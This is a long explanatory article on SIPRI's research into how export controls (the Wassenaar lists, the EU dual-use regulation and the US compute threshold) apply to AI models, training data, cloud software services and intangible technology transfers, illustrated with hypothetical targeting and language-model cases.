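# SIPRI's research on export controls for AI and other emerging technologies

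## How export controls work and what SIPRI studies

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before a company, university or individual sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. They apply to weapons and to dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), such as lasers, navigation equipment, encryption software and some chemicals. States designed these laws around things that cross a border, where a customs officer can in principle stop them.

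The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute founded in 1966, studies exports that do not fit this picture well. *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* (March 2026), by SIPRI senior researcher Kolja Brockmann, examines when these need an export licence. In *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (2018), Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta asked a similar question about expertise, which can cross a border when an engineer travels. Brockmann reports that many governments are unclear about how the international standards apply to AI in their own control systems, and that exporters struggle to comply as a result.

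Export controls traditionally apply to all destinations and aim to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from those who would misuse them. Sanctions, which people often confuse with export controls, target a particular state or buyer in order to change its behaviour. Bromley and Maletta make this distinction in a June 2026 backgrounder for SIPRI, but they acknowledge that it has become less clear, because the United States has used export controls to bargain in trade talks and China has used them to retaliate. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to control items that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. To decide which items to control, governments rely mostly on lists drawn up by four groups of supplier states.

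### The four regimes and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The multilateral export control regimes are informal groups that work by consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, covers nuclear equipment, materials and technology. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, covers exports that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, covers missiles and uncrewed aircraft capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use items, and is the regime that SIPRI's work on AI discusses most often.

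The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), a cold war body through which a group of Western states restricted exports to the Eastern Bloc from 1950. COCOM's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to disband it, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, and Russia joined the talks on a successor in September 1995. Negotiators reached agreement that December in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague, and the new body began work in 1996 with 33 members. It now has 42, still including Russia. China applied in the 2000s, but its application stalled over members' doubts about its proliferation record.

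The terms that exporters now have to apply to trained AI models date from COCOM's last years. In the early 1990s, its members narrowed their controls on know-how by giving technology its own subsection in each part of the list and controlling only what was "required" for a listed item. According to Bromley and Maletta, all four regimes took this structure as their baseline.

Wassenaar keeps two control lists. The munitions list has 22 main entries, including tanks, warships and ammunition, with separate entries for software and technology. The dual-use list has nine categories, including electronics, computers, sensors and aerospace, each with one subsection for software and another for technology. All 42 states must agree to add an item, which has let Russia block new entries in recent years.

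That veto applies only to the lists. Each government decides alone whether to approve a particular export, and Wassenaar's decisions are only "politically binding", according to a description published by the World Trade Organization (WTO). The lists bind exporters only where a law puts them into force. Many non-members still use them. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, count at least 22 states outside both Wassenaar and the European Union that use the Wassenaar or EU dual-use list, including Israel, Singapore and Pakistan.

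### From a list to a licence

The relevant EU law is Regulation 2021/821, usually called the dual-use regulation. The regulation applies directly in every member state, and its Annex I combines the lists of all four regimes. Member states may also control other items for reasons of public security or human rights. The regulation replaced a 2009 one, which was in force when Bromley and Maletta wrote their 2018 paper, so some of the legal detail in that paper is out of date.

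The exporter must first compare the item with the control list. The tests for that comparison are hard to apply to AI, and a separate section covers them. An unlisted item can still need a licence under a catch-all control, which depends on how the buyer intends to use it. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*, gives the main triggers: use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and, for surveillance tools, likely use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights. A catch-all takes effect when the authority tells the exporter that a licence is necessary, or when the exporter asks whether one is.

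Exporters apply for a licence to a national authority, which in Sweden is the Inspectorate of Strategic Products, according to the Swedish Government's report on export control in 2025. They must name the end user, the destination and the end use. An individual licence covers one end user in one country, while a global licence covers several items, countries and end users. A general authorisation lets any exporter who meets its conditions ship certain items to countries such as Japan or the United States.

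The type of licence required can matter as much to a company as the control list. Bromley and Maletta collected reports that in 2014 Germany required an individual licence for every transfer of intrusion software (tools for secretly monitoring phones and computers) by Gamma International. Until 2016, Italy let Hacking Team sell such software under a single licence valid for several years and destinations. Gamma later reportedly moved this work to countries outside Wassenaar. According to Bromley and Maletta, governments publish too little about the licences they grant for anyone to tell whether strict licensing drove the company out.

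Officials assess the risk of an export before deciding whether to license it. If a dual-use item is going to a foreign army, police force or similar body, EU member states must apply the criteria they use for arms exports. Bromley and Brockmann divide the human rights part of this assessment into three steps. Officials look at the situation in the recipient country and at its attitude to human rights and the laws of war. They take special care where the UN, the EU or the Council of Europe has established that serious violations occurred. They must refuse the licence if they find a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the item to commit or facilitate such violations. Wassenaar recommends that exporters of conventional weapons weigh a similar risk but makes no equivalent recommendation for dual-use items, so outside the EU the test depends on national law.

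Governments then share some of their licensing decisions with each other. EU member states exchange information on all dual-use licences they approve or refuse. Wassenaar members also report transfers and refusals, but only for certain dual-use items bound for destinations outside the group. These exchanges make it harder for a rejected buyer to try another supplier unnoticed.

An approval may come with conditions. Bromley writes in a separate article that end-use controls restrict who may use an item after delivery, and where and how they may use it. EU exporters must also keep detailed records for five years, which inspectors can check. Brockmann writes that enforcement for software and data has to rely on specialised procedures, such as audits with digital forensics, because there may be no shipment to intercept. Penalties in the United States include large fines and prison. In 2009, a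 court there sentenced a retired university professor to four years for arms export violations involving a Chinese citizen.

### Software, technology and intangible transfers

The regimes define software as a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". They define technology more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This information can be technical data, including blueprints, plans, formulae, models and manuals, or technical assistance, meaning instruction, skills training, working knowledge or consulting. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, and "use" covers operation, installation and maintenance.

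An AI model can be classed as software or as technical data. If it runs as part of a program, it fits most naturally under the software entries. But the examples of technical data also include "models", listed between diagrams and formulae, and Brockmann says the list could "conceivably" cover algorithms, training data and fully trained models. That caution is fair, because the examples suggest the drafters had engineering documents in mind.

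Bromley and Maletta use three cases to explain how controlled software and technology can be transferred between countries. In the first, someone carries a CD-ROM of controlled software across a border, which is a tangible transfer of what they class as tangible goods. In the second, someone emails controlled technical data to another country. They still class the data as tangible goods, because data must be stored on a physical medium, but the transfer is intangible. In the third, an expert travels abroad to give a training workshop and discusses controlled knowledge there, so both the knowledge and the means of transfer are intangible. Only the email and the workshop are intangible transfers of technology.

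"Tangible goods" is an odd term for an emailed file, and SIPRI's usage has changed. The 2026 guide by Bromley and Brockmann classes software and technical data as "intangible" items. The label makes little difference. Whether a control list covers an item doesn't depend on how it is transferred, so a manual that needs a licence when posted also needs one when emailed. The means of transfer does affect how likely anyone is to notice the export.

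The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) counts sending software or technology outside the EU by email or any other electronic means as an export, just like shipping it on a disc. Member states disagree about how this applies to cloud servers.

The 2009 regulation could not govern the movement of people, and it covered speech only when someone described technology over the telephone. A separate EU measure from 2000 dealt with help given in person, such as at a workshop, mainly where it concerned weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's summary, *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force*, lists new controls on technical assistance among the main changes of 2021. Those controls depend on the end use, so a workshop for a civilian customer can go ahead without a licence even where emailing the same material would require one, unless national law goes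 further.

### SIPRI's programme and its methods

Bromley directs SIPRI's Dual-Use and Arms Trade Control Programme, where Maletta and Brockmann are senior researchers and Lauriane Héau is a researcher. According to its page, *Dual-use and arms trade control*, the programme also has projects to strengthen national control systems in the EU, South East Europe, the Middle East, Africa and South East Asia. This work probably helps the researchers get officials to talk, but it also means they write about a profession they work alongside.

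The current work goes back to two papers from April 2018. Bromley and Maletta covered software and know-how in general, while Brockmann and Robert Kelley covered 3D printing, where a design file can partly replace a shipment of parts. AI came up fairly early, and Brockmann's SIPRI biography lists a 2022 book chapter on applying export controls to it. SIPRI's *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software* (2024) examined the 2018 questions in the missile field, using cases of actual or possible violations.

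From 2025 the papers focus on particular kinds of software. *Spyware as a service* (2025), by Brockmann and Héau, examines surveillance tools that run on a cloud server. Bromley and Maletta's *The Militarization of Technology*, published that November, uses facial recognition to show how civilian AI ends up in military and police equipment. A SIPRI (2025) paper from December considers AI as a tool for licensing officials and exporters. Brockmann published a backgrounder on algorithms, data and models three months later.

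SIPRI's methods have stayed much the same. Its researchers read control lists, regulations and national guidance, ask the people who apply them how they do it, and show drafts to outsiders. For the 2018 paper, Bromley and Maletta interviewed or corresponded with licensing officials and with export control officers at companies, universities and research institutes. They then discussed a draft at a two-day workshop in Stockholm with, according to SIPRI, 28 experts from 15 European countries and the United States. The institute presented a draft of its report on spyware (SIPRI 2025) at a webinar in June 2025. Some of the work is closer to data collection. With the spyware report, SIPRI published a map showing where companies that made surveillance tools were active in August 2025.

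Research of this kind is good at finding out what the rules are and where officials interpret them differently, but less good at measuring how often licences are used or rules are broken. In 2018 only nine of the EU's 28 member states reported having issued general licences of their own, and Bromley and Maletta found it hard to get accurate data on how much exporters used them. Illegal transfers are even harder to count, because an email leaves little physical trace and studies of known violations miss those that were never discovered. Wassenaar keeps its deliberations confidential, so accounts of who blocked what are usually unconfirmed. Even when a transfer is well documented, its effect on a weapons programme may be unclear. Bromley and Maletta could not cleanly separate the contribution of stolen documents from that of trained people and purchased equipment.

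The AI backgrounder is based on less evidence than the 2018 paper. Brockmann reasons from the legal definitions and from how developers build a model, and he cites no decision to grant or refuse a licence for an AI model. His account of how the rules could apply may well be right, but it is a specialist's reading of the law that licensing authorities have not yet publicly confirmed.

SIPRI discloses who paid for most of these publications. The US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security Program funded the 2018 project and co-hosted its workshop. The Open Society Foundations supported the work on cloud-based spyware, and the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office paid for the 2026 guide. The Australian Department of Defence is funding a project on China's export controls. The facial recognition paper and the AI backgrounder are part of a project on the militarization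 of technology led by Privacy International, a campaign group, and funded by the philanthropic organisation Luminate. Nothing suggests that a funder dictated a finding, but funders do seem to have influenced the choice of subject. As might be expected, the two papers for Privacy International's project focus on misuse by armies and police and give less space to the burden of controls on AI developers.

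## When an AI model, data set or algorithm needs an export licence

The Wassenaar lists have no entry for AI models in general, so a developer who wants to export one has to work out whether it belongs with a listed item, such as a military drone. Brockmann's backgrounder for SIPRI explains how to do this under the existing rules. The developer first checks whether a list describes the model itself. If not, the developer looks at how closely it is tied to a listed item, then at the exemptions, and finally at the catch-all controls.

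### The wording of the tests

Some entries describe software by its purpose. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022), entry ML21 covers military software and ML22 covers military technology. ML21.b includes software for determining the effects of weapons and software specially designed for military command and intelligence systems. An AI program made for one of these purposes needs a licence, just as any other program would. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page has a newer edition from 2025.

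Most other military AI software would come under ML21.a, which covers software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production, operation or maintenance of listed military equipment. The software entries on the dual-use list use similar wording. ML21.c covers software that lets unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. This could matter a good deal for AI, because a recognition model may be the main difference between a commercial drone and a military one.

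Brockmann's example of software that meets the "specially designed" test is a program that enables a specific function in a controlled item. He adds that some states apply the test more strictly than others. This is probably partly because Wassenaar defines "required" but not "specially designed", and undefined terms have their ordinary dictionary meaning. For some hardware, Wassenaar explains "modified" as a change that gives a non-military item military capabilities equivalent to those of an item built for military use. This explanation doesn't formally extend to ML21, but it seems a sensible guide to whether fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) has brought a civilian model under control.

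ML22.a covers technology "required" for the development, production, operation or upkeep of listed military items. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition, this means only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The test is easiest to apply where an entry contains a figure. For example, one entry covers certain submarine motors with an output above 0.75 megawatts, so an engineer can look for the know-how that gets a motor above that output. Many military entries have no figure. ML15.a covers image processing equipment "specially designed for military use" with no threshold for accuracy or speed, so an exporter of training data for such equipment has to judge what makes the equipment military.

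Required technology can also have civilian uses, and it stays controlled even when applied to an unlisted product. National authorities have given exporters some guidance on the test, but little of it concerns AI. Bromley and Maletta report that Germany published examples of controlled and uncontrolled technology in 2016. Dutch guidance treats a telephone description as controlled only if the listener could reproduce the information from it.

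Brockmann was cautious about whether "technical data" includes algorithms and models. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) is clearer for British exporters. Its military section includes algorithms, source code and models in an expressly non-exhaustive list of examples of technology. An algorithm must still be "required" to be controlled, and the UK defines that word as Wassenaar does.

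The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts technology that is "in the public domain", basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. It also exempts software that is in the public domain or generally available. "In the public domain" means available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright alone doesn't count as a restriction. Software is "generally available" if shops or websites sell it from stock without restriction and users can install it without substantial help from the supplier. Basic scientific research is work done principally to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

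ML22 repeats these exemptions for military technology, but ML21 has no matching note for military software. The general software exemption appears at the start of the dual-use list, but it refers to "the Lists" in the plural. Someone who wanted to publish the code of a military AI system could therefore argue that the exemption applies, but would be unwise to rely on it without asking the licensing authority.

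Catch-all controls differ between regimes. Wassenaar's applies to unlisted dual-use items for military use in a destination under an arms embargo. Bromley and Maletta explain that the other three regimes' catch-alls cover any unlisted item, whatever its destination, if it may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that deliver them. None of the four covers an ordinary commercial model sold to the army of a country that is not under an arms embargo. US law gives the government more discretion. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, a student note in a Berkeley law journal, points out that unlisted items of US origin remain subject to controls based on the end user and end use.

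### Signs of purpose during development

Because the two main tests are hard to apply to AI, Brockmann suggests looking at how developers made the item. He divides the work into four stages: defining the model's goals, gathering and preparing training data, choosing a learning method and classifiers (algorithms that sort inputs into categories), and training the model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Evidence that the item is meant for a particular purpose tends to build up over these stages.

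Brockmann thinks general learning algorithms would mostly fail the "required" test, even where the finished model needs a licence, because they come early in development and have so many uses. Training data is "not inherently enabling" either. But developers usually have to structure, label and trim raw data before it is much use, and their choices increasingly reflect what they want the model to do. He makes an exception for methods that learn from large unlabelled data sets. A trained model provides the most evidence of whether a licence is needed, because the data and classifiers have shaped what it can do.

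Brockmann also thinks that a military purpose is easier to establish because many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary data set. He gives no figures for how many do this, and the purpose would be harder to establish if producers came to rely on adapting commercial models.

The approach works better for "specially designed" than for "required". Design depends on purpose, and project goals and labels are direct evidence of purpose. Whether information is "required" depends on what it contributes to performance. A team might label 100,000 images for a military customer and find that they barely improve the system, while photographs from a traffic study turn out to be decisive. Judging by the team's intentions would give the wrong answer in both cases. Comparing the system's performance with and without the data would provide better evidence, and developers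 often run such comparisons anyway.

### A hypothetical targeting system

Suppose a company in an EU country wants to send three things to a drone manufacturer outside the EU: a vision algorithm that anyone can download, a private set of photographs of military vehicles that the company's staff have labelled by type, and a targeting model that the company trained on those photographs for use in a military drone. Wassenaar's munitions list covers such drones under ML10.c, and the EU's military list has the same software and technology entries.

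The algorithm almost certainly needs no licence. No control list entry describes it, and nobody designed or modified it for military equipment. It isn't "peculiarly responsible" for finding tanks, since the same code could sort fruit. It is also in the public domain if people are free to pass it on. The catch-all controls would matter only if the manufacturer were supplying an embargoed army or a programme for weapons of mass destruction, and even then the manufacturer could download the algorithm.

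The photographs are not software, because they contain no instructions for a computer to run, but control list entry ML17.f might still cover them. It applies to "libraries" specially designed or modified for military use with listed equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement defines a library as a collection of technical information, "reference to which may enhance the performance" of a system. Brockmann doesn't discuss this entry, and whether it fits is uncertain. A drone that compares its camera images with stored photographs is referring to a library, but a neural network learns from the photographs during training and doesn't use them afterwards.

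ML22.a is the more convincing basis for controlling the photographs. The targeting model is military software, and the labelled photographs are "required" for its development if they are what enables it to distinguish tanks from lorries. The exemptions don't apply, because the company has kept the data set private and made it for a practical purpose. The photographs would still be controlled if the company sold them to a video game studio, since required technology stays under control even when someone uses it for an unlisted product. A catch-all control would be relevant only if the licensing authority decided that neither entry applied.

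The model needs a licence on almost any reading. If the company sends it together with the program that runs it, ML21.a applies, because the company designed this software for the operation of a listed drone. If the customer means to install it on a commercial drone, ML21.c probably applies instead. The weights on their own are harder to classify. The UK government defines a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, whereas a file of weights consists of numbers. The weights may therefore count as technology under ML22, but they would easily pass the "required" test because they enable the drone to recognise its targets. No exemption applies, since the model is neither public nor basic research, and no catch-all is needed because the model is already on the list.

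The example is easy partly because every photograph shows a military vehicle. If the set mostly showed ordinary traffic, with a few army lorries, and the company sold it to any customer, the case for a licence would be much weaker. Brockmann accepts that off-the-shelf products like this may still end up in sensitive military systems.

### A general-purpose language model

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a large language model trained on a broad, mostly unlabelled collection of text. No Wassenaar entry describes the model, and the developer did not design it for a listed item. Examining the training data reveals little about the model's purpose, because the developer intended it to be useful for nearly everything.

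The "required" test is also awkward here because it covers "only that portion" of technology that produces the controlled performance. That makes sense for a manual with one sensitive chapter, but nobody can readily divide a language model's weights this way. If the model has absorbed some information that would need a licence as a document, an official has to treat the whole model as controlled or leave it alone, and leaving it alone seems much more likely.

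Publishing the model openly would probably exempt it in any case, depending on the terms. A licence that forbids users to share the weights, or limits access to approved users, restricts "further dissemination", so the model may not be in the public domain. The exemption for generally available software may not apply either, because it refers to software that is "sold", and the developer is giving the model away. Catch-all controls are also difficult to apply, because they depend on the end use or end user, and a developer who puts a file on a public website may never learn who downloads it.

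Adapting the model can change the result. If a contractor fine-tunes it to help run a military command system, ML21 could cover the new version because it has been modified for that purpose, while the original still needs no licence. However, a foreign army can download the original and fine-tune it at home, which involves no further export to license.

Brockmann concedes that controls cannot cover all transfers of widely applicable data and models "without causing serious disruption to AI development and commercial trade". His judgement about trade is hard to dispute. But his method works best on narrow models with carefully curated data and is least useful for general models, and he observes that multi-purpose and open-source models are increasingly in demand for military and security systems.

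### The research exemption and the H5N1 papers

The exemption for published material is limited because publishing can itself count as an export. The Dutch licensing authority told Ron Fouchier of Erasmus University to apply for an export licence before publishing his research on how a strain of H5N1 bird flu could be adapted to become transmissible to mammals. According to Bromley and Maletta, he applied and received one, but he and the university then went to court to argue that he had never needed it. They said that the work was basic scientific research and that all the information in it was already in the public domain.

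A Dutch court rejected both arguments in September 2013 and upheld the licence requirement. In July 2015, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the university had no standing, because it had received the licence and so had suffered no harm. This left the lower court's decision as the only ruling on the exemptions. Bromley and Maletta knew of no similar case in the EU by 2018. They found that several governments preferred to leave sensitive publications to the universities. In Flanders, for example, researchers report to an ethics committee or a contact point for dual-use research.

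For AI, the case matters most to researchers who work on narrow military problems. An academic who plans to publish a model for recognising military vehicles is in a comparable position to Fouchier, whose work concerned a dangerous pathogen. The academic can't safely assume that the weights are exempt just because they are about to be published. The model is also unlikely to count as basic research, because it has an obvious practical aim. The Dutch ruling is less of a concern for developers of general language models, which have no such direct link to a listed item.

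Bromley and Maletta mention one proposal to draw the line more clearly by using technology readiness levels, a scale NASA introduced to measure how mature a technology is. This might work for a jet engine, which takes years to get from the laboratory to the factory. It would be harder to apply to a trained model, because the file that accompanies a research paper may also be the finished product.

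### The US threshold for model weights

In January 2025, the United States tried a control that did not depend on purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on the spread of advanced AI that mainly concerned chips but also controlled the weights of some advanced closed-weight models (models whose developers do not publish the weights). According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the new list entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS had decided that the amount of computation was a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

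According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, the rule did not control open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they exceeded the threshold. The exemption for closed models would therefore have widened whenever someone published a stronger open model. Companies with headquarters in the United States and certain allied countries could also export closed weights under a licence exception, other than to countries under an arms embargo. BIS set security conditions for storing the weights of the most advanced US models abroad.

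A compute threshold is more practical than the Wassenaar tests because developers can estimate how much computation they used and don't have to show what the model is for. The threshold would have covered a powerful closed language model that no Wassenaar entry describes. But it would almost certainly have missed the hypothetical targeting model, because a small network that recognises vehicles needs only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. Neither approach would have stopped the developer of the open-weight language model from publishing it. Cremean expects many controls on AI software to be ineffective and argues that any future ones should be narrow.

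The Commerce Department abandoned the rule before exporters had to comply with it. BIS (2025) had allowed them 120 days from publication, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the deadline as 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the department said in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. This announcement did not repeal the regulation, and that November Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release was itself legally a "rule". According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to weigh the risks and decide for themselves whether to comply.

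## Why transfers of software and know-how are hard to control

An exporter who knows that an item needs a licence still has to work out when an export takes place. This is fairly easy for a crate of lasers but much harder for software as a service, where customers use a program on a cloud server without downloading it. Many AI developers sell access to their models this way, so users receive answers but not the model weights.

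### The steps of a cloud service

In *Spyware as a service*, Brockmann and Héau of SIPRI describe three parties: the software provider, the cloud company that runs the server, and the end user. They identify four actions that might count as an export.

The provider first uploads the program. If the server is abroad, a complete copy of the software has left the country, even if nobody there can read it. Whoever controls access, usually the provider, then lets the customer use the program. No code moves at this point, but EU law also treats "making available" software to people outside the EU as an export. The cloud company's staff may need access to maintain the service, which could expose the code to engineers in another country. Finally, the customer downloads the results, which are separate from the program and may need their own licence, for example if they contain design data for a missile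 part.

To decide which of these actions is an export, a licensing authority may need to know where the server and all three parties are, who really controlled access, and whether the provider made the software available to the cloud company, the customer or both. Even the server's location can be hard to establish, because cloud companies move data according to demand and cost. Bromley and Maletta report that lawyers advise exporters to write storage locations and limits on staff access into their contracts, but that cloud companies often cannot or will not agree.

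### One transaction under different national rules

Suppose a company sells a customer in Brazil access to an engineering program on the dual-use list. The program runs on a rented server in Singapore, and the cloud company's maintenance staff work in India.

A German company would need a licence for the upload, because Germany's licensing authority, BAFA, treats moving controlled software to a server outside the EU as an export. Giving the Brazilian customer access to the software may require a second licence, either for an export or for brokering. If the company uploaded the program to a server in Frankfurt instead, it would not need a licence for the upload but might still need one to give the customer access.

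A Dutch company using a server in Singapore to share controlled software with a user in Brazil would need a licence for Brazil, but generally not for Singapore. The Netherlands bases the licence requirement on where the user is, provided the server is secure. It expects at least end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the intended recipient can undo. Bromley and Maletta add that the Dutch authorities can also restrict where the server is for military and particularly sensitive dual-use items.

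SIPRI groups the United Kingdom with the Netherlands, but British guidance is more permissive about software as a service. The UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* gives the example of a company that offers controlled design software on its intranet. Using the software doesn't require a licence, but accessing or downloading the results abroad may require one if they contain controlled technology. On this reading, a British company could let the Brazilian customer run the program but would have to check whether the results contained controlled technology. It would not need a licence for the maintenance staff in India if it had protected the software and did not intend them to see it.

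An American company would probably not need a licence. According to SIPRI, the United States does not regard access as an export if end-to-end encryption of a recognised standard prevents the cloud company from reading the software. The exception doesn't cover classified software, customers on the Entity List (foreign parties subject to special US restrictions) or servers in countries under an arms embargo. It is more useful for storing software than for running it, since a server normally has to decrypt code before executing it. But the trade association DIGITALEUROPE points out in *Export Controls Tech Transfers* (2021) that US officials also issued advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that providing software as a service is not an export.

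German and British rules also differ when nobody abroad uses the software. If the only customer were in the company's own country, a German company would still need a licence to use the server in Singapore, but a British one would not. The UK government gives the example of naval gun designs that a company stores abroad but that only its employees in the UK can open. The user's location is a better guide than the server's to who benefits from the software. However, the provider has to know where its users are, and customers can disguise their location with a virtual private network.

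### The argument over encryption

DIGITALEUROPE wants the EU to adopt something close to the US position. It argues that an encrypted file is useless to whoever holds it, so an export occurs only when someone outside the EU decrypts and opens the file. Companies would no longer need licences for data they store abroad but never open there. They would also have a reason to encrypt more data and could compete with US companies on equal terms. The association says that software as a service involves no export either, because users never receive the code.

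There is a strong case for exempting encrypted storage from export controls, as long as the keys stay secure. Exempting software services is harder to justify, because a customer can do harm with a program without possessing it. For example, a police force can misuse the matches from a facial recognition service without having the code. SIPRI similarly objects that relying on encryption alone could draw attention away from end users and what they do with the software. It could also hinder investigators who lack the skills to reconstruct who had access.

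Under British guidance, encrypting a transfer doesn't remove the need for a licence. But the destination is wherever the intended recipient is, so storing an unreadable copy on a foreign server isn't an export in itself. The UK government also holds the owner of the technology responsible, even if a cloud company controls access on the owner's behalf.

EU guidelines on intangible transfers could reduce these differences. The European Commission was considering them in 2021, and SIPRI said in February 2025 that they were in preparation. That October, the industry group DIGITALEUROPE was still suggesting wording in its *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025), including that whoever controls the decryption keys or passwords should be treated as the exporter. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version since. Guidelines might not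 resolve the differences, however. The EU's 2016 guidance on encryption products was not binding and gave no concrete examples of which systems to control.

### Detecting and proving a violation

Email raises similar problems. According to an analysis cited by Bromley and Maletta, some states treat reading a controlled attachment abroad as an export, while others see no breach if the reader doesn't pass on the contents. British guidance requires a licence even for employees who open their own company's controlled files on a business trip. An inspector would be unlikely to notice such a trip unless the company had recorded it.

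Authorities therefore depend heavily on exporters' records. British inspectors ask for a description of the technology, the recipient, the dates and the person responsible for the transfer. But a company can falsify these records or leave transfers out. Dutch customs officials doubted that they could check whether companies met the security conditions for cloud storage, or detect companies that generated false data.

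Investigators can find more evidence once they suspect a particular company. They can look for business documents, internal messages and payments, and experts who travel to give advice often carry notes or files. In cloud cases, investigators may need digital forensics to recover access records and show who gave whom access to the software. They also have to prove intent, and SIPRI notes that states may struggle to claim jurisdiction.

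Some people export controlled technology without realising it. Under the UK government's guidance, an academic who sends controlled technology to a foreign colleague for peer review needs a licence. So does a speaker who shows it on a video call with viewers abroad, and the speaker is expected to find out where each intended recipient is. Bromley and Maletta found that very few scientists knew enough about export controls. Some universities responded poorly when officials approached them, and officials often lost their contacts because of staff turnover. The European Union has since produced compliance guidance for research organisations, with example scenarios and a list of warning signs.

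### AI and distributed ledgers as tools for licensing authorities

Authorities also struggle with the exports that companies do declare, because in most states their resources have not kept up with their workload. In *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, Brockmann and Héau (2025) consider whether AI and distributed ledgers could help control exports of pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment. A distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, keeps identical copies of a record on many computers, so it is very hard to alter an entry unnoticed.

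Brockmann and Héau's most concrete example of a licensing authority using AI comes from South Korea. The Korean Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control uses a system called IXCRS for the initial classification of large numbers of items for nuclear power plants and research reactors. Brockmann and Héau give no figures for its accuracy. Customs services seem to be adopting AI faster, to assign tariff codes and choose shipments for inspection.

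For biological items, Brockmann and Héau propose that a licensing authority train a large language model on its past applications and classifications. The model would check the exporter's classification and flag documents that resemble earlier false ones, and an official would make the decision. Cybersecurity requirements and legal limits on reusing applicants' data could hinder this. Exporters can already buy AI classification tools, and Brockmann and Héau warn that dishonest exporters could use AI to get misclassified items past the authorities.

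Smugglers sometimes alter end-user certificates, for example by removing a clause that forbids re-export. Another proposal is for a licensing authority to run a closed blockchain ledger for these certificates, verify the identity of everyone who joins and timestamp every change. This would expose later tampering but could not stop a buyer from submitting a false certificate. Interest in such systems has declined, and TradeLens, a shipping ledger created by Maersk and IBM, failed for lack of support.

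These tools would probably help most with paperwork for physical shipments. They can only check what exporters submit, so they would not detect a file that someone emailed without applying for a licence.

### What a transferred file enables

The effect of an undetected transfer depends on what the recipient can do with it. Bromley and Maletta concluded in 2018 that software and technical data often have a limited effect on a weapons programme unless the recipient also gains tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from experience and is hard to write down. Even a recipient with both the data and the skill often achieves less without controlled physical goods.

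The first case is the Soviet atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the first US bomb. Soviet scientists still needed four years to detonate their own, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. The documents could not convey the judgement that the Los Alamos scientists had developed through repeated tests, so the Soviet scientists had to work out many of the processes for themselves.

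Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked as a metallurgist at the uranium enrichment company URENCO in the Netherlands, brought Pakistan not only illicitly acquired centrifuge blueprints but also his own experience and his contacts among clandestine suppliers. China gave Pakistan enriched uranium and weapon designs but, as a US official put it, "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". The scholar Michael Aaron Dennis argues that China's help hardly affected how quickly Pakistan built a bomb, because Pakistani scientists still had to learn how to make one.

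In the third case, the supplier offered training as well as technology. In the 1970s, the Chinese company Xian Aero-Engine approached Rolls-Royce about buying the Spey jet engine and assembling it in China, hoping to learn how to make its own version. The company failed to master the technology, partly because it produced so few engines. It was also reluctant to tell the British engineers what it was doing, which made their help less useful.

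None of these cases proves that a lack of tacit knowledge caused the delay. The Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium, while Khan had data, skill and suppliers at the same time. Bromley and Maletta partly blame the Spey failure on China's reliance on buying complete foreign weapon systems. They caution that the relationship between data and skill varies with the weapon, the country and the period. In their view, a lack of tacit knowledge can slow a determined state but won't stop it in the long run, and computers now do calculations that once required experts.

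The three cases all concern hardware, so they are an imperfect guide to AI. A trained model for recognising military vehicles doesn't need a factory to turn it into a product. The recipient still has to make it work with a drone's camera and test it, but many civilian programmers could do much of this.

### How far automation lowers the barrier

In their 3D printing paper for SIPRI (2018), Brockmann and Kelley explain that a "build file" describes an object's exact shape and the settings for the printer. In 2013, the US company Defense Distributed released the file for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times before US authorities stopped the company from distributing it. But most plastic guns are unreliable and may injure the user. Another company printed a working metal pistol that year on a machine that cost more than half a million dollars. It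 sold the gun for $11,900, over ten times the price of a conventional equivalent.

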